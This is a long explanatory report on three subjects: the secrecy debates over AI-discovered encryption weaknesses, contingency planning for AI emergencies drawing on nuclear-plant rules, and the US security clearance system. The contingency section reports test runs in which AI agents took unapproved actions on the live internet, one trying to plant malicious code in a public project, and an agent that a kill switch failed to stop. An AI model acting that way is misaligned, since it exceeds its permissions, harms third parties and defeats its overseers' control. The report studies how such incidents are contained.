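On Monday, a few hours before the papers appeared, two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and federal agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Holders of cryptocurrency, which depends on digital signatures, were also nervous. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer with an advance copy, told them publicly that the result did not appear to affect Bitcoin or Ethereum.

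Kobeissi later asked why Anthropic had left it to "random folks like me" to reassure people, The Block reported in *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). The mathematician Elliot Glazer went further and said the secrecy itself had caused the panic. Aaronson makes a milder complaint in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), that Anthropic could have released the paper once the rumours began, since nothing was in imminent danger.

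In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Mallory Knodel (2026) faulted commentators for not waiting for the disclosure, and argued that it was perverse to read the creation of a careful review body as evidence of catastrophe. Knodel added that responsible communication sometimes means waiting.

Both sides have a point, but about different dates. On November 16 Anthropic had a new attack and good reason to ask outsiders whether someone could make it practical, and two weeks is a short time for that. By November 29 the experts had seen the work and the public was frightened, so the remaining secrecy protected very little. Anthropic could have said that the lattice result did not threaten deployed systems without giving attackers anything they could use.

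But reporters would have responded to that sentence by asking whether Anthropic knew of anything that did threaten deployed systems, which it did. If a company denies only false rumours, its silence soon reveals which ones are true. This may not be why Anthropic kept quiet, but anyone with both a harmless secret and a harmful one has the same problem.

### How a paper's title leaked

The title of the main lattice paper became public about eleven hours before the paper did. Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the Cardano cryptocurrency, had received a briefing and posted a cryptographic hash of the title so that he could later prove he had been briefed. (The Block attributed the hash to Kobeissi, but Aaronson and thezvi both name Hoskinson.) A hash function always turns the same text into the same short string of characters, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string.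 Once the paper was out, anyone could hash its title and see that the strings matched.

People can guess a hashed title. Security researcher Michael DeBono used the AI models Gemini and Fable to generate plausible titles and checked their hashes until one matched. The Block's *Cryptographer says forthcoming Anthropic result does not appear to affect Bitcoin* (2026) repeated the calculation and got the same result.

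If a title involves ten choices of wording, with ten plausible options for each, there are ten billion candidates. A computer that checks ten million a second would get through them in about 17 minutes. Hoskinson left out the usual protection, a salt, which is a random string that the author adds to the text before hashing it and reveals only later. A salt of 128 random bits would have multiplied the number of candidates by about 3 × 10^38.

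The title named the type of algorithm and the kinds of lattice it attacks, which was enough for Aaronson to explain to readers which problems were, in principle, no longer safe from quantum computers. This did no harm, because the attack was impractical and Anthropic published the same evening. If the attack had been practical, a rival laboratory could have learned from those 20 or so words where to look and that the search would succeed. People who receive advance copies should therefore keep the title confidential too.

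### The weaknesses that the companies withheld

On Wednesday, December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption in current use. It did not say what they were, and many readers assumed a connection to Anthropic's papers, published two days earlier. On Thursday, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's lattice work. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that the British agency had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer.

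The two parts of the American announcement seemed to contradict each other. In a joint statement with the White House's cyber office and the civilian cybersecurity agency, the NSA said that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". In a separate advisory, it urged operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

Both can be right. National security systems carry military commands and intelligence that may need to stay secret for decades, and a foreign service can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them later, when it is able to. Agencies may also use equipment they buy now for years. Otto (2026) noted in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that a rule requiring quantum-resistant algorithms in new purchases for these systems was due to take effect on January 1. The risk to a person's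 bank account is far smaller, and Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery. Still, denying an "immediate and widespread" threat was a poor choice of words, because the denial would hold even if the threat were immediate but narrow, or widespread but years away.

Over the following days, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, as AFP relayed in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). According to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the request came before the November rumours and let small, tightly defined teams continue if they coordinated closely with the agency.

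VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, traced the private talks back to the summer and reported that Google was also involved, to a lesser extent. By this account, the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused.

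OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed part of this on December 5 in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They also promised stronger safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used encryption. They announced no pause, and AFP took the statement as apparent confirmation that the tests were continuing.

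### What defenders could do with a bare warning

A warning that doesn't describe the flaw is of little use if the only remedy is to fix it. PHP users who had heard in August that something was wrong could have done little except take their websites offline. Encryption users could act on such a warning because a replacement already existed, and they could switch to it without knowing what was wrong with the old system. The government had been pushing agencies towards the replacement for months. An order that Trump signed in June set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most valuable systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026).

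The NSA could therefore give advice that made sense without any explanation. It told operators to list every place where their systems use encryption, make sure they could swap algorithms quickly, and require post-quantum algorithms in new purchases. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* also mentions the built-in software that starts up a device, which operators should protect early because they may not be able to change it after purchase. Anthropic and OpenAI brought the migration of their own systems forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, and that many people would get it through automatic updates.

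Operators could not work out which systems to change first or how many months they had. An administrator with a hundred old machines and a budget to replace ten needs to know whether the weakness affects all the older algorithms or only some. Someone whose encrypted files have been stolen needs to know whether the thief might soon be able to read them. Independent cryptographers could not test the discovery, look for a cheaper defence, or check whether the officials' reassurance was justified. Publishing the lattice papers had made all of that possible within a day. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, responded to those papers by urging researchers to develop alternatives to structured lattices as a backup.

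Buterin was much less happy with the December warning and criticised it the same evening. He thought officials should at least have named the affected algorithms. They could have done so without revealing the method, much as Project Zero publishes the name of a product without disclosing the flaw.

Officials offered little public argument for their silence, but it can be defended on the grounds that naming an algorithm is an attention hazard. If VandeHei is right that a full break would need a great deal of computing power, a foreign intelligence service would learn from the name which algorithm to use that power on.

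However, the NSA's own advice had largely revealed the answer. It advised operators who could not yet use post-quantum encryption to use the strongest approved older options, and referred them to its 2015 list. Wang (2026) pointed out in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* that anything on the list was presumably still safe for the time being. Elliptic curve cryptography, which protects much of the web, comes in several sizes, and the common 256-bit size is not on the list. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda also concluded within hours that 256-bit curves were probably broken, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Filippo Valsorda says NSA advisory means 256-bit elliptic curves are likely broken* (2026). The next day, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve.

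The agency probably could not have avoided this. Telling people which algorithms to use as a stopgap shows everyone else which ones it no longer trusts, but giving no stopgap advice would have left operators of old equipment without guidance.

Other people's guesses were less careful. Gongora's *Digital security* quotes Cloudflare's Matthew Prince, who had been briefed by AI companies, telling a questioner to assume that the problem affected anything using elliptic curves or RSA, another common cryptographic system. According to Wang, the Financial Times reported that RSA was not affected. Companies that relied on RSA therefore had contradictory information and no official statement to settle the matter. Wang also suggested that the NSA had known of the weakness since 2015 and had kept quiet to spy. The evidence for this is thin, and Whitehouse described the discovery as new, but the theory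 is difficult to refute while the details are secret.

By December 3, any competent intelligence service could have worked out the likely answer. Those who still didn't know it were mostly administrators who do not read cryptographers' blogs. Buterin was right on this point, and a line advising operators to replace 256-bit elliptic curves first would have helped attackers little more than the advisory already had. His argument would be weaker if the agency's advice had not already reduced the possibilities, or if defenders had no replacement ready.

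### Whether to slow the research as well

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supported withholding discoveries but opposed refraining from making them. She welcomed closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and academics, and called it essential to disclose threats to working systems responsibly, particularly when people need time to prepare (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*).

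The argument against slowing down has two main premises. First, people trust an encryption system because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so less testing means less reason for trust. Second, nobody can confine a mathematical discovery to one country or a few laboratories, so a pause in America would not stop adversaries from making the same discovery. OpenAI and Anthropic cited Goldwasser when they defended their tests the next day. All three have a stake in the answer, since the companies sell AI models and Goldwasser co-founded a firm that sells encryption products.

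The second premise has some support, since two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months. But both had models that rivals lacked and a great deal of computing power. An adversary with weaker models may be a year or more behind, and theft is the quickest way to catch up. Research that nobody has done cannot be stolen, which is the best argument for the NSA's request. That argument does not apply to the weaknesses the companies had already found, for which restricting access to a few people does more good than a pause.

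The value of a delay also depends on how long defenders need. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, so holding a rival back for six months would help them considerably. US agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, until the end of 2031 for signatures, and until 2035 for most of the rest. A six-month delay would make little difference to them, and they would gain more from an early, specific warning about what to replace first.

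## Contingency plans for AI emergencies

When OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in working encryption, each company had to decide whom to tell, how much to say and who could keep studying the problem. A contingency plan answers such questions before the emergency. The American rules on defending nuclear sites, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Licensee Safeguards Contingency Plans*, define these plans in a way that also suits AI companies. A plan must set out in advance the decisions and actions to take, the information people need to carry them out, and who is responsible for each one.

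### What the plans have to cover

If someone steals a model's weights, the company cannot get them back, because the thief can make copies. The company can still find out which model the thief took, close the route the thief used, and warn people the model could be used to attack.

A company may also have to shut off a model that acts outside its instructions. The UK's AI Security Institute did this on July 28, 2026, during a test of hacking skills in which AI agents had internet access. Staff noticed unusual data transfers, then ended the test runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken unapproved actions on the live internet, and one agent had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project.

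That was a fairly easy case, because the institute controlled the machines and no customers depended on the agents. Switching off a commercial model would also cut off any hospitals and banks that use it, so the plan has to specify who can give the order and how those customers will cope. The shutdown may also fail. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions a startup that paused testing after its "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

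If a company suddenly discovers something dangerous, such as the encryption weaknesses, it needs a list of officials to contact and a way to stop the result spreading internally. An attack on a data centre, whether by intruders or over a network, involves guards, police and the electricity supplier. The attack may also be cover for a theft, so staff might need to follow two plans at once.

### What companies and governments have published

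AI companies have made public very little about what they would do in an emergency. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through the aftermath of a catastrophe. They thought the most likely one was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios and said it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. According to Curi, the planning was mainly about educating members of Congress. That would not help contain a disaster, but the companies hope to shape the laws Congress passes afterward.

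Companies publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they watch for and the precautions they would take. These are often vague about emergencies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to make its weights "extremely difficult" to steal once its models became capable enough, with details to come later. It gave the company 10% for how precisely it had defined its containment measures. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds in the industry for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommended that developers write escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly.

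Laws have focused on reporting. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They must report such an incident to the state within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a company that discovers a theft before anyone is hurt may not have to report it as one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter on this point, since companies that sign it agree to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days.

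Both texts also cover loss of control, though Apollo Research complained in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) that policymakers lacked a shared understanding of the term.

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), and a national standards committee issued an emergency guide for generative AI services that September. US planning is less extensive. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, described the government's AI Action Plan as a high-level blueprint that leaves gaps in coverage. In November 2026, California and members of Congress proposed powers to shut down AI systems in an emergency, but Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* pointed out that the proposals did not define what would trigger those powers.

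Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes a framework for the period after an AI system has escaped human control, a period he says very little earlier work covers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for separate playbooks for the companies that build models, the companies that use them, and regulators, and for exercises that simulate the theft of a model.

### The argument for secrecy

The argument for keeping a plan secret has three premises: an adversary who knows the plan can avoid or exploit it, the plan contains the names, places and thresholds the adversary would need to do so, and the company can keep it secret.

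The first premise is true of adversaries who can adapt to a plan. If a plan describes what sets off an alarm, a thief can try to avoid setting it off. If it shows that a certain alarm will make the company shut down its service, someone who wants an outage can trigger that alarm on purpose. The premise fails for accidents such as fires, which don't adapt to a plan. It is weaker for steps that work even when the thief expects them, such as changing every password. AI systems may also read published plans, so a plan for regaining control of a model should work even if the model knows the plan.

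The second premise is true of most complete plans. It supports removing the names and thresholds, which is a much smaller step than hiding the whole document.

The third premise gets weaker as more people learn the plan. Suppose each person who knows it has a 1% chance of leaking it each year, independently of the others. With 20 people, the chance that it stays secret for a year is 0.99^20, or about 82%. With 200 people, it is about 13%. A serious response to stolen weights could easily involve 200 people across company staff, cloud providers, investigators and several government agencies. The private planning that Curi described had reached a reporter.

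A company should therefore write a plan that would still mostly work after a leak. Reyes (2004), in *Withholding Sensitive Unclassified Information Concerning Nuclear Power Reactors from Public Disclosure*, gave similar advice to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). He wrote that when information is already public, it may be better to revise the security programme than to try to withhold the information.

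### Rehearsal, trust and deterrence

Responders need access to a plan in order to rehearse it. RAND has run exercises in which participants play senior officials advising the president during an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports that participants in one exercise, on a "robot insurgency", wanted a detailed response plan in place before the crisis began, along with faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks and sturdier infrastructure.

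This is a good reason to share a plan with responders, but not necessarily with everyone, since soldiers routinely rehearse secret plans. Publication becomes necessary when members of the public are responders themselves. For example, a hospital that relies on an AI model needs to know in advance what will happen if its supplier switches the model off, and it can't learn this from a plan the supplier keeps secret.

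Keeping contingency plans secret makes it harder for companies to earn public trust. People who learn from a news report that companies are preparing for a catastrophe may reasonably wonder whether the plans protect the public or the companies. Publishing the plans lets people check. Having an independent inspector read a secret plan partly substitutes for publishing it, if people trust the inspector.

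Deterrence is the most direct reason to publicize contingency plans, because a threat cannot discourage someone who has never heard of it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world automatically if anyone attacks, but has not yet announced it, so the machine deters nobody. Someone thinking of stealing model weights will be deterred only if they believe that the attempt will probably fail or that punishment will follow.

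That belief doesn't require much detail. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the NRC ordered nuclear plants to strengthen their defences. The NRC's *power reactor security requirements* (2009) disclosed that the changes included more patrols but withheld the specifics. A potential attacker could learn that the plants had become harder targets, but not where the guards would be.

Deterrence is a limited argument for publishing contingency plans. It probably works better on an employee, who risks losing a career and going to prison, than on a foreign intelligence service whose officers will never face an American court. Publishing a weak plan will also encourage theft.

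### The two plans of a nuclear plant

An American nuclear plant has one plan for releases of radiation and another for armed attack, and the law treats them very differently.

Federal regulations set 16 standards that the radiological plan must meet (eCFR, *Emergency plans*). The NRC will not issue an initial operating licence for a power reactor without reasonable assurance that people can and will take adequate protective measures. Within about 10 miles of most plants, planners must prepare for evacuation and sheltering and consider handing out potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine. Within about 50 miles, they must plan to protect food supplies. Operators classify emergencies by fixed action levels, based partly on measurements of plant systems and any radioactive release. They hold regular exercises and correct the faults these reveal.

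Much of this has to be public because thousands of residents must act on it. The rule requires regularly telling residents how they will hear of an emergency and what to do first, such as staying indoors and listening to a local radio station.

The plan against attack, called a safeguards contingency plan, lists the events that start a response, such as a breached barrier or a bomb threat, and the objective for each. It also covers the chain of command, the site's layout and defences, the number of armed responders and the capabilities of local police. A table called the responsibility matrix shows who makes each decision.

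A nuclear site's contingency plan is Safeguards Information, a legal category for unclassified details of how nuclear sites protect themselves. Under eCFR's *Protection of Safeguards Information*, the category includes the size, weapons and arrival times of response forces. Readers must generally have a need to know, undergo an FBI criminal-records check and be found trustworthy and reliable. The rule listing what the plan must contain is public, so only the completed plan is restricted. People independent of the security programme's managers must review the plan, and NRC staff inspect the detailed procedures.

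The two plans are not fully separate. An attack could cause a radiation release, so the defence plan must keep working during the evacuation. Evacuation routes could also help a terrorist trap a crowd, but Reyes explained that the NRC releases them because residents routinely receive them.

Officials have also drawn the line between public and sensitive information badly. In 2004, Reyes's staff advised that most emergency-planning information was not sensitive, but recommended keeping incoming documents non-public and reviewing them only on request. The commissioners agreed. Satorius (2015), in *Reviewing Documents for Public Release Using Sensitive Unclassified Non-Safeguards Information Guidance*, estimated that this policy left nearly 1,500 documents on emergencies and fire protection unreviewed in 2014 alone.

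The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, discovered the practice only in July 2014. It and four other organisations asked the NRC to change it (Lochbaum, *NRC Restores Public Access to Information*, 2015), and all four commissioners agreed (NRC, *Commission Voting Record*, 2015). The new policy covered only later documents, so anyone who wanted the older ones still had to request them. For a decade the NRC had withheld all the emergency plans by default, with hardly anyone deciding that a particular plan was dangerous.

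### Splitting a plan for stolen weights

An AI company could avoid that mistake by separating the public and protected parts as it writes the plan. The table shows this separation for a hypothetical company whose most capable model has been stolen.

| Subject | Publish | Protect |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | That the company investigates every suspected theft | The signs that start an investigation |
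| Declaring an emergency | The evidence that obliges the company to declare one | Evidence from a live investigation |
| Command | The job titles of the person in charge and the deputy | Names, private telephone numbers and home addresses |
| Closing the route | That the company may disconnect a data centre | The order of the steps and how long each takes |
| Remaining copies | That the company will secure them | Where they are |
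| Outside help | Which agencies the company will call | Arrival times and the size of each team |
| Warning the public | The deadline and the channel | Draft warnings that describe unfixed flaws |
| Rehearsals | How often they happen and which faults the company has fixed | Faults it has not fixed |
| Consequences for the thief | That the company will help prosecutors | How investigators would trace the thief |

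The nuclear rules support most of these choices. For example, they protect information about arrival times and uncorrected weaknesses but let officials consider releasing information about weaknesses that a plant has corrected.

Thresholds are the hardest item, because a theft plan needs two kinds. The threshold for detecting a theft should stay secret, since a thief could try to stay below it. The threshold for declaring an emergency should be public. Otherwise, a company that wants to avoid publicity can decide afterwards that the theft wasn't serious enough to count. Publishing this threshold gives the thief little help, because it applies only after the company has found the theft. Somani and colleagues found that the industry has no clear thresholds for loss of control, which suggests that companies still have work to do on thresholds.

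The company should also prepare a detailed list of the model's abilities in advance, keep it secret, and release most of it soon after a theft, leaving out detailed instructions for causing harm. Before a theft, thieves could learn from the list why the model is worth stealing. Afterwards, the thief can test the model directly, but hospitals, banks and software maintainers still don't know what to expect.

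Pieces of information that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. The company might publish the name of the firm that will send investigators, and the firm's website might give the address of its only nearby office. Anyone with a map could then estimate how soon the investigators would arrive. The nuclear rules require officials who release a formerly protected document to check that it does not reveal protected information when combined with other material.

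Someone outside the company also needs to read the right-hand column. The NRC can inspect a nuclear plant's secret procedures, but no American law makes an AI company get its plan for responding to theft approved before it trains or runs a model. Until one does, the company could let an outside reviewer with no stake in the result read the whole plan, watch a rehearsal, and state publicly whether the staff managed to carry it out.

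## How military security clearances work

The US government uses published rules to decide whether each of millions of soldiers, civil servants and employees of private contractors can be trusted with secret information. How closely investigators look at a person depends on how secret the information is that the person wants to read.

### The three levels and their limits

Executive Order 13526, whose full text appears in the Obama White House's *21st Century Government*, sets three classification levels according to how much damage a leak could do. Officials mark information Confidential if they could reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they could expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they could expect "exceptionally grave damage". An official might mark the dates of a military exercise Confidential, a flaw in a fighter aircraft's radar Secret, and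 the name of a spy inside a foreign government Top Secret.

Executive Order 13526 does not define "serious" or "exceptionally grave" damage in lives or dollars, so two careful officials can disagree about a document's classification level. If they have significant doubt about the level, they must choose the lower one. They can also classify a collection of individually harmless facts if the facts together reveal something that meets the standard.

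The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security". That rule would protect a university study of how language models store facts about grammar, but it gives much less protection to a study of how well the same models find flaws in military software.

People with access to classified information can challenge a marking they think is wrong. Agencies must give them an impartial review and protect them from retaliation. Someone without access can't use this procedure and usually doesn't know what there is to challenge.

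### A finding made inside an AI company

If engineers at an AI company use the company's own money and computers to discover that an unreleased model can plan an attack on the electricity grid, officials can't classify the finding, even though the order lists infrastructure weaknesses among the subjects that can be classified. Other laws, such as export rules, may restrict what the company does with the finding, but the company decides whether to tell anyone.

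A government contractor or grant recipient who produces something that seems to need classifying must protect it as if it were already classified and promptly send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. An AI safety group working on a federal grant could therefore lose control of its own result.

When the National Security Agency tests a model, its measurements can be Secret while the company's own remain unclassified, even if both show the same thing. Under Trump's June 2026 order, the agency decides which models count as covered frontier models, as Lennett explained. The order bars agencies from using its voluntary framework to require companies to clear their models with the government first, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026).

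Employees need clearances to learn the government's result and may not repeat it. They would have to track which facts they found themselves and which they heard from officials, and a cautious company lawyer might tell them not to publish either.

A few laws apply directly to private work. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret, even if the government did not fund it. The Atomic Energy Act restricts nuclear weapons data, known as Restricted Data, regardless of who produced it.

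### Sponsorship, the questionnaire and the investigation

A government agency, or a company that already holds a clearance, must sponsor each applicant for work that requires access to classified information. The applicant must normally be a US citizen, but agencies can give a foreign expert limited access to particular information classified no higher than Secret.

The applicant then completes Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a questionnaire of more than 100 pages. It asks for ten years of addresses and jobs, and for details of relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, arrests and mental health. It also asks about illegal drug use in the past seven years. Lying on the form is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

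A simpler form, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, is slowly replacing the SF-86. The Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials in charge of vetting reform, reported that agencies collected just over 300 of the new forms between April and June 2026 and plan to use the new form for all vetting by September 2027 (*Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, 2026).

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95% of the government's background investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. For a Secret clearance, investigators rely mainly on records, such as fingerprints, police files and credit reports. For Top Secret, an investigator also interviews the applicant, colleagues, neighbours and any former spouse.

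Some intelligence agencies add a polygraph test. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent* page lists separate directives on polygraphs and on searches of public social media. DCSA is trying to use AI to make what one of its officials called "little tiny decisions" and then pass them up to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*).

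Many applicants start work before the final decision. An agency can make a preliminary decision based on a clean form, fingerprints and a few quick checks. About 80% of people going through federal vetting don't have to wait for the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). That estimate includes people in jobs without classified work, and only about half of agencies supplied data. Someone who starts early may spend months on unclassified tasks.

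### The thirteen guidelines

An adjudicator reads the investigators' report and decides whether to grant the clearance, using the criteria in the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*. This directive, usually known as SEAD 4, has been in force since June 2017. It comes from the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees clearance policy across the government as the Security Executive Agent.

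SEAD 4 has thirteen guidelines. Three concern loyalty: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, and preference for a foreign country. Seven cover private life: sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions and crime. The other three cover outside activities, computer use and the handling of protected information.

Each guideline explains the concern, then lists facts that raise it and facts that mitigate it. Under the finance guideline, for example, unpaid debts raise a concern because someone short of money may be tempted to sell secrets. The concern weakens if the debts came from a medical emergency and the person acted responsibly. It's much harder to overcome if they came from gambling that the person hid.

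Adjudicators must weigh these facts under the "whole-person concept", which means considering all reliable information about a person, good and bad. They look at how serious the conduct was, how recent and frequent it was, how old the person was at the time, and whether it is likely to happen again. There is no points system. One serious problem or a pattern of small ones can be enough for a denial. Adjudicators must not hold mental health counselling alone against an applicant.

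Adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, so doubt counts against the applicant, unlike in a criminal trial. An honest person with a complicated life can therefore be refused a clearance that a less trustworthy person with a simple file would get.

An adjudicator can also approve a clearance with conditions, such as extra monitoring or regular financial statements, or with a warning about future conduct. In rarer cases, an agency can waive a substantial problem if the benefit of employing the person clearly outweighs the risk.

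### Agreements, access and continuous vetting

A successful applicant signs a nondisclosure agreement that lasts for life. Some agreements, particularly for intelligence work, also require the person to submit later writing for government review before publishing it.

The person now has eligibility, which differs from access. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, distinguishes people who use their clearance in a current job from people whose eligibility is valid but whose work doesn't require it. Under SEAD 4, trying to read files beyond one's need-to-know is a security concern, even for people who use their clearance at work. The OpenAI engineer accused in October 2026 of looking up executives' travel documents would have raised this concern if the accusation is true and he had held a clearance.

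Investigators used to re-examine Top Secret holders about every five years and Secret holders about every ten. Someone could be arrested or go bankrupt soon after a review, and if nobody reported it, the government might not find out for years. DCSA stopped offering these reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions.

Continuous vetting replaces periodic reinvestigations. Computers regularly check criminal, financial and other records about cleared people and alert security staff to anything new. Cleared people must also report certain events themselves, such as foreign travel and some foreign contacts. The government had enrolled its whole national security workforce by January 2025, according to the *PV Admin Transition Report* (2025).

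Continuous vetting finds things that nobody reported, but staff then have to investigate them. Czyz (2026) told Congress in *Personnel Vetting* that alerts had risen from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in spring 2025. The number of alert cases waiting for further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in spring 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Continuous vetting also detects only events that leave a record, so it may miss an employee who has begun quietly copying documents but has good credit and no arrests.

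### Denial and appeal

An agency that intends to deny or withdraw a clearance must generally explain its reasons in writing and let the person respond. An employee of a defence contractor receives a statement of reasons and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, where they can have a lawyer and call witnesses. Either side can then take the case to an appeal board.

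In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a board reviewing federal employment disputes could not second-guess the substance of a clearance decision, and judges have since generally declined to do so as well. A person whose appeal fails can usually apply again after a year if a sponsor is still willing. A cleared person has no comparable appeal when refused a particular file by an official who thinks their work doesn't require it.

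### Compartments and secure rooms

Access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, or SCI, requires more than a Top Secret clearance and a general need-to-know. SCI is mostly intelligence that could expose the spies, satellites or code-breaking behind it. Officials divide it into compartments and admit people to each by name. A newcomer is briefed, or "read in", and signs a further agreement. When the work ends, a security officer reads the person out, and former colleagues in the compartment must stop discussing its contents with them.

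Special access programmes similarly restrict information about particular projects, such as a new aircraft. An agency may create one only if the threat to the information is exceptional and the normal rules can't protect it. The agency must also keep the number of people with access reasonably small.

Compartments have stricter entry rules. Under SEAD 4, people need a special waiver to enter one if they have served at least a year in prison on a sentence longer than a year, received a dishonourable discharge, or been declared mentally incompetent by a court.

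People may read and discuss SCI only in a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, or SCIF (pronounced "skiff"). A SCIF can be a single room or a whole building, with alarms, controlled doors and walls that keep conversations from being overheard. Visitors leave their phones and smartwatches outside, and researchers can't take notes home. The computers have no ordinary internet connection, so an AI model used there has to run on an approved classified network rather than through its developer's public service.

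If the government put the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in late 2026 in a compartment, a cryptographer with a Top Secret clearance could still know nothing about them. Compartments limit how much one disloyal person can give away, but they also make it harder for the right expert to notice a mistake.

### How a company gets cleared

Under the National Industrial Security Program, a private company's employees can't do classified work until the company itself has a clearance. As with individuals, a government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor the company for a real contract. The company's chief executive and the managers in charge of security must get personal clearances, and the company must set up a programme to detect insiders who might steal or leak. Most employees of a large cleared company may still have no clearance.

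Investigators also check whether foreigners could control the company. It must disclose foreign shareholders who own a significant stake (generally 5% or more), foreign directors, and large debts or revenue from abroad. A foreign stake doesn't automatically disqualify a company, and the remedy depends on how much power the stake gives its owner. If a foreign fund owns 8% and has no seat on the board, the board may only have to pass a resolution excluding the fund from classified matters. A foreign owner with full control may have to transfer its voting rights to government-approved American citizens, while keeping the profits. AI companies that have raised billions from foreign investors would have to go through this review before taking on classified contracts.

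DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and covers 90% to 95% of classified contracts across the government, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026). Inspectors are supposed to review each facility about every 12 or 18 months. In fiscal year 2025 they conducted about 4,600 reviews, or one per facility every 2.7 years on average. Some of these sites hold no classified material and probably need less attention, but the shortfall is large. That year DCSA also recorded 815 violations, including cases where classified information ended up on an unclassified computer.

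### How many people hold clearances and how long they wait

Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office told Congress in February 2026 that the government relies on more than four million people with clearances, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up*. The most recent detailed official count cited in ClearanceJobs' *How many people have a top secret security clearance* (2022) was from 2019, when 4.2 million people were eligible for clearances, 1.3 million of them for Top Secret. The trade news site ExecutiveGov reports that about 948,000 employees of private companies are now in continuous vetting, roughly a quarter of everyone enrolled.

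Overbaugh (2026) told Congress in *Overbaugh Written Statement* that DCSA conducted 426,400 Secret-level and 142,800 Top Secret-level background investigations in fiscal year 2025.

The table shows the average number of days from the start of the paperwork to the final decision, for the fastest 90% of cases. The figures for contractors come from ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026), and the rest from the Performance Accountability Council.

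| Group and period | Top Secret level | Secret level |
|---|---|---|
| Whole government, October to December 2025 | 205 | 92 |
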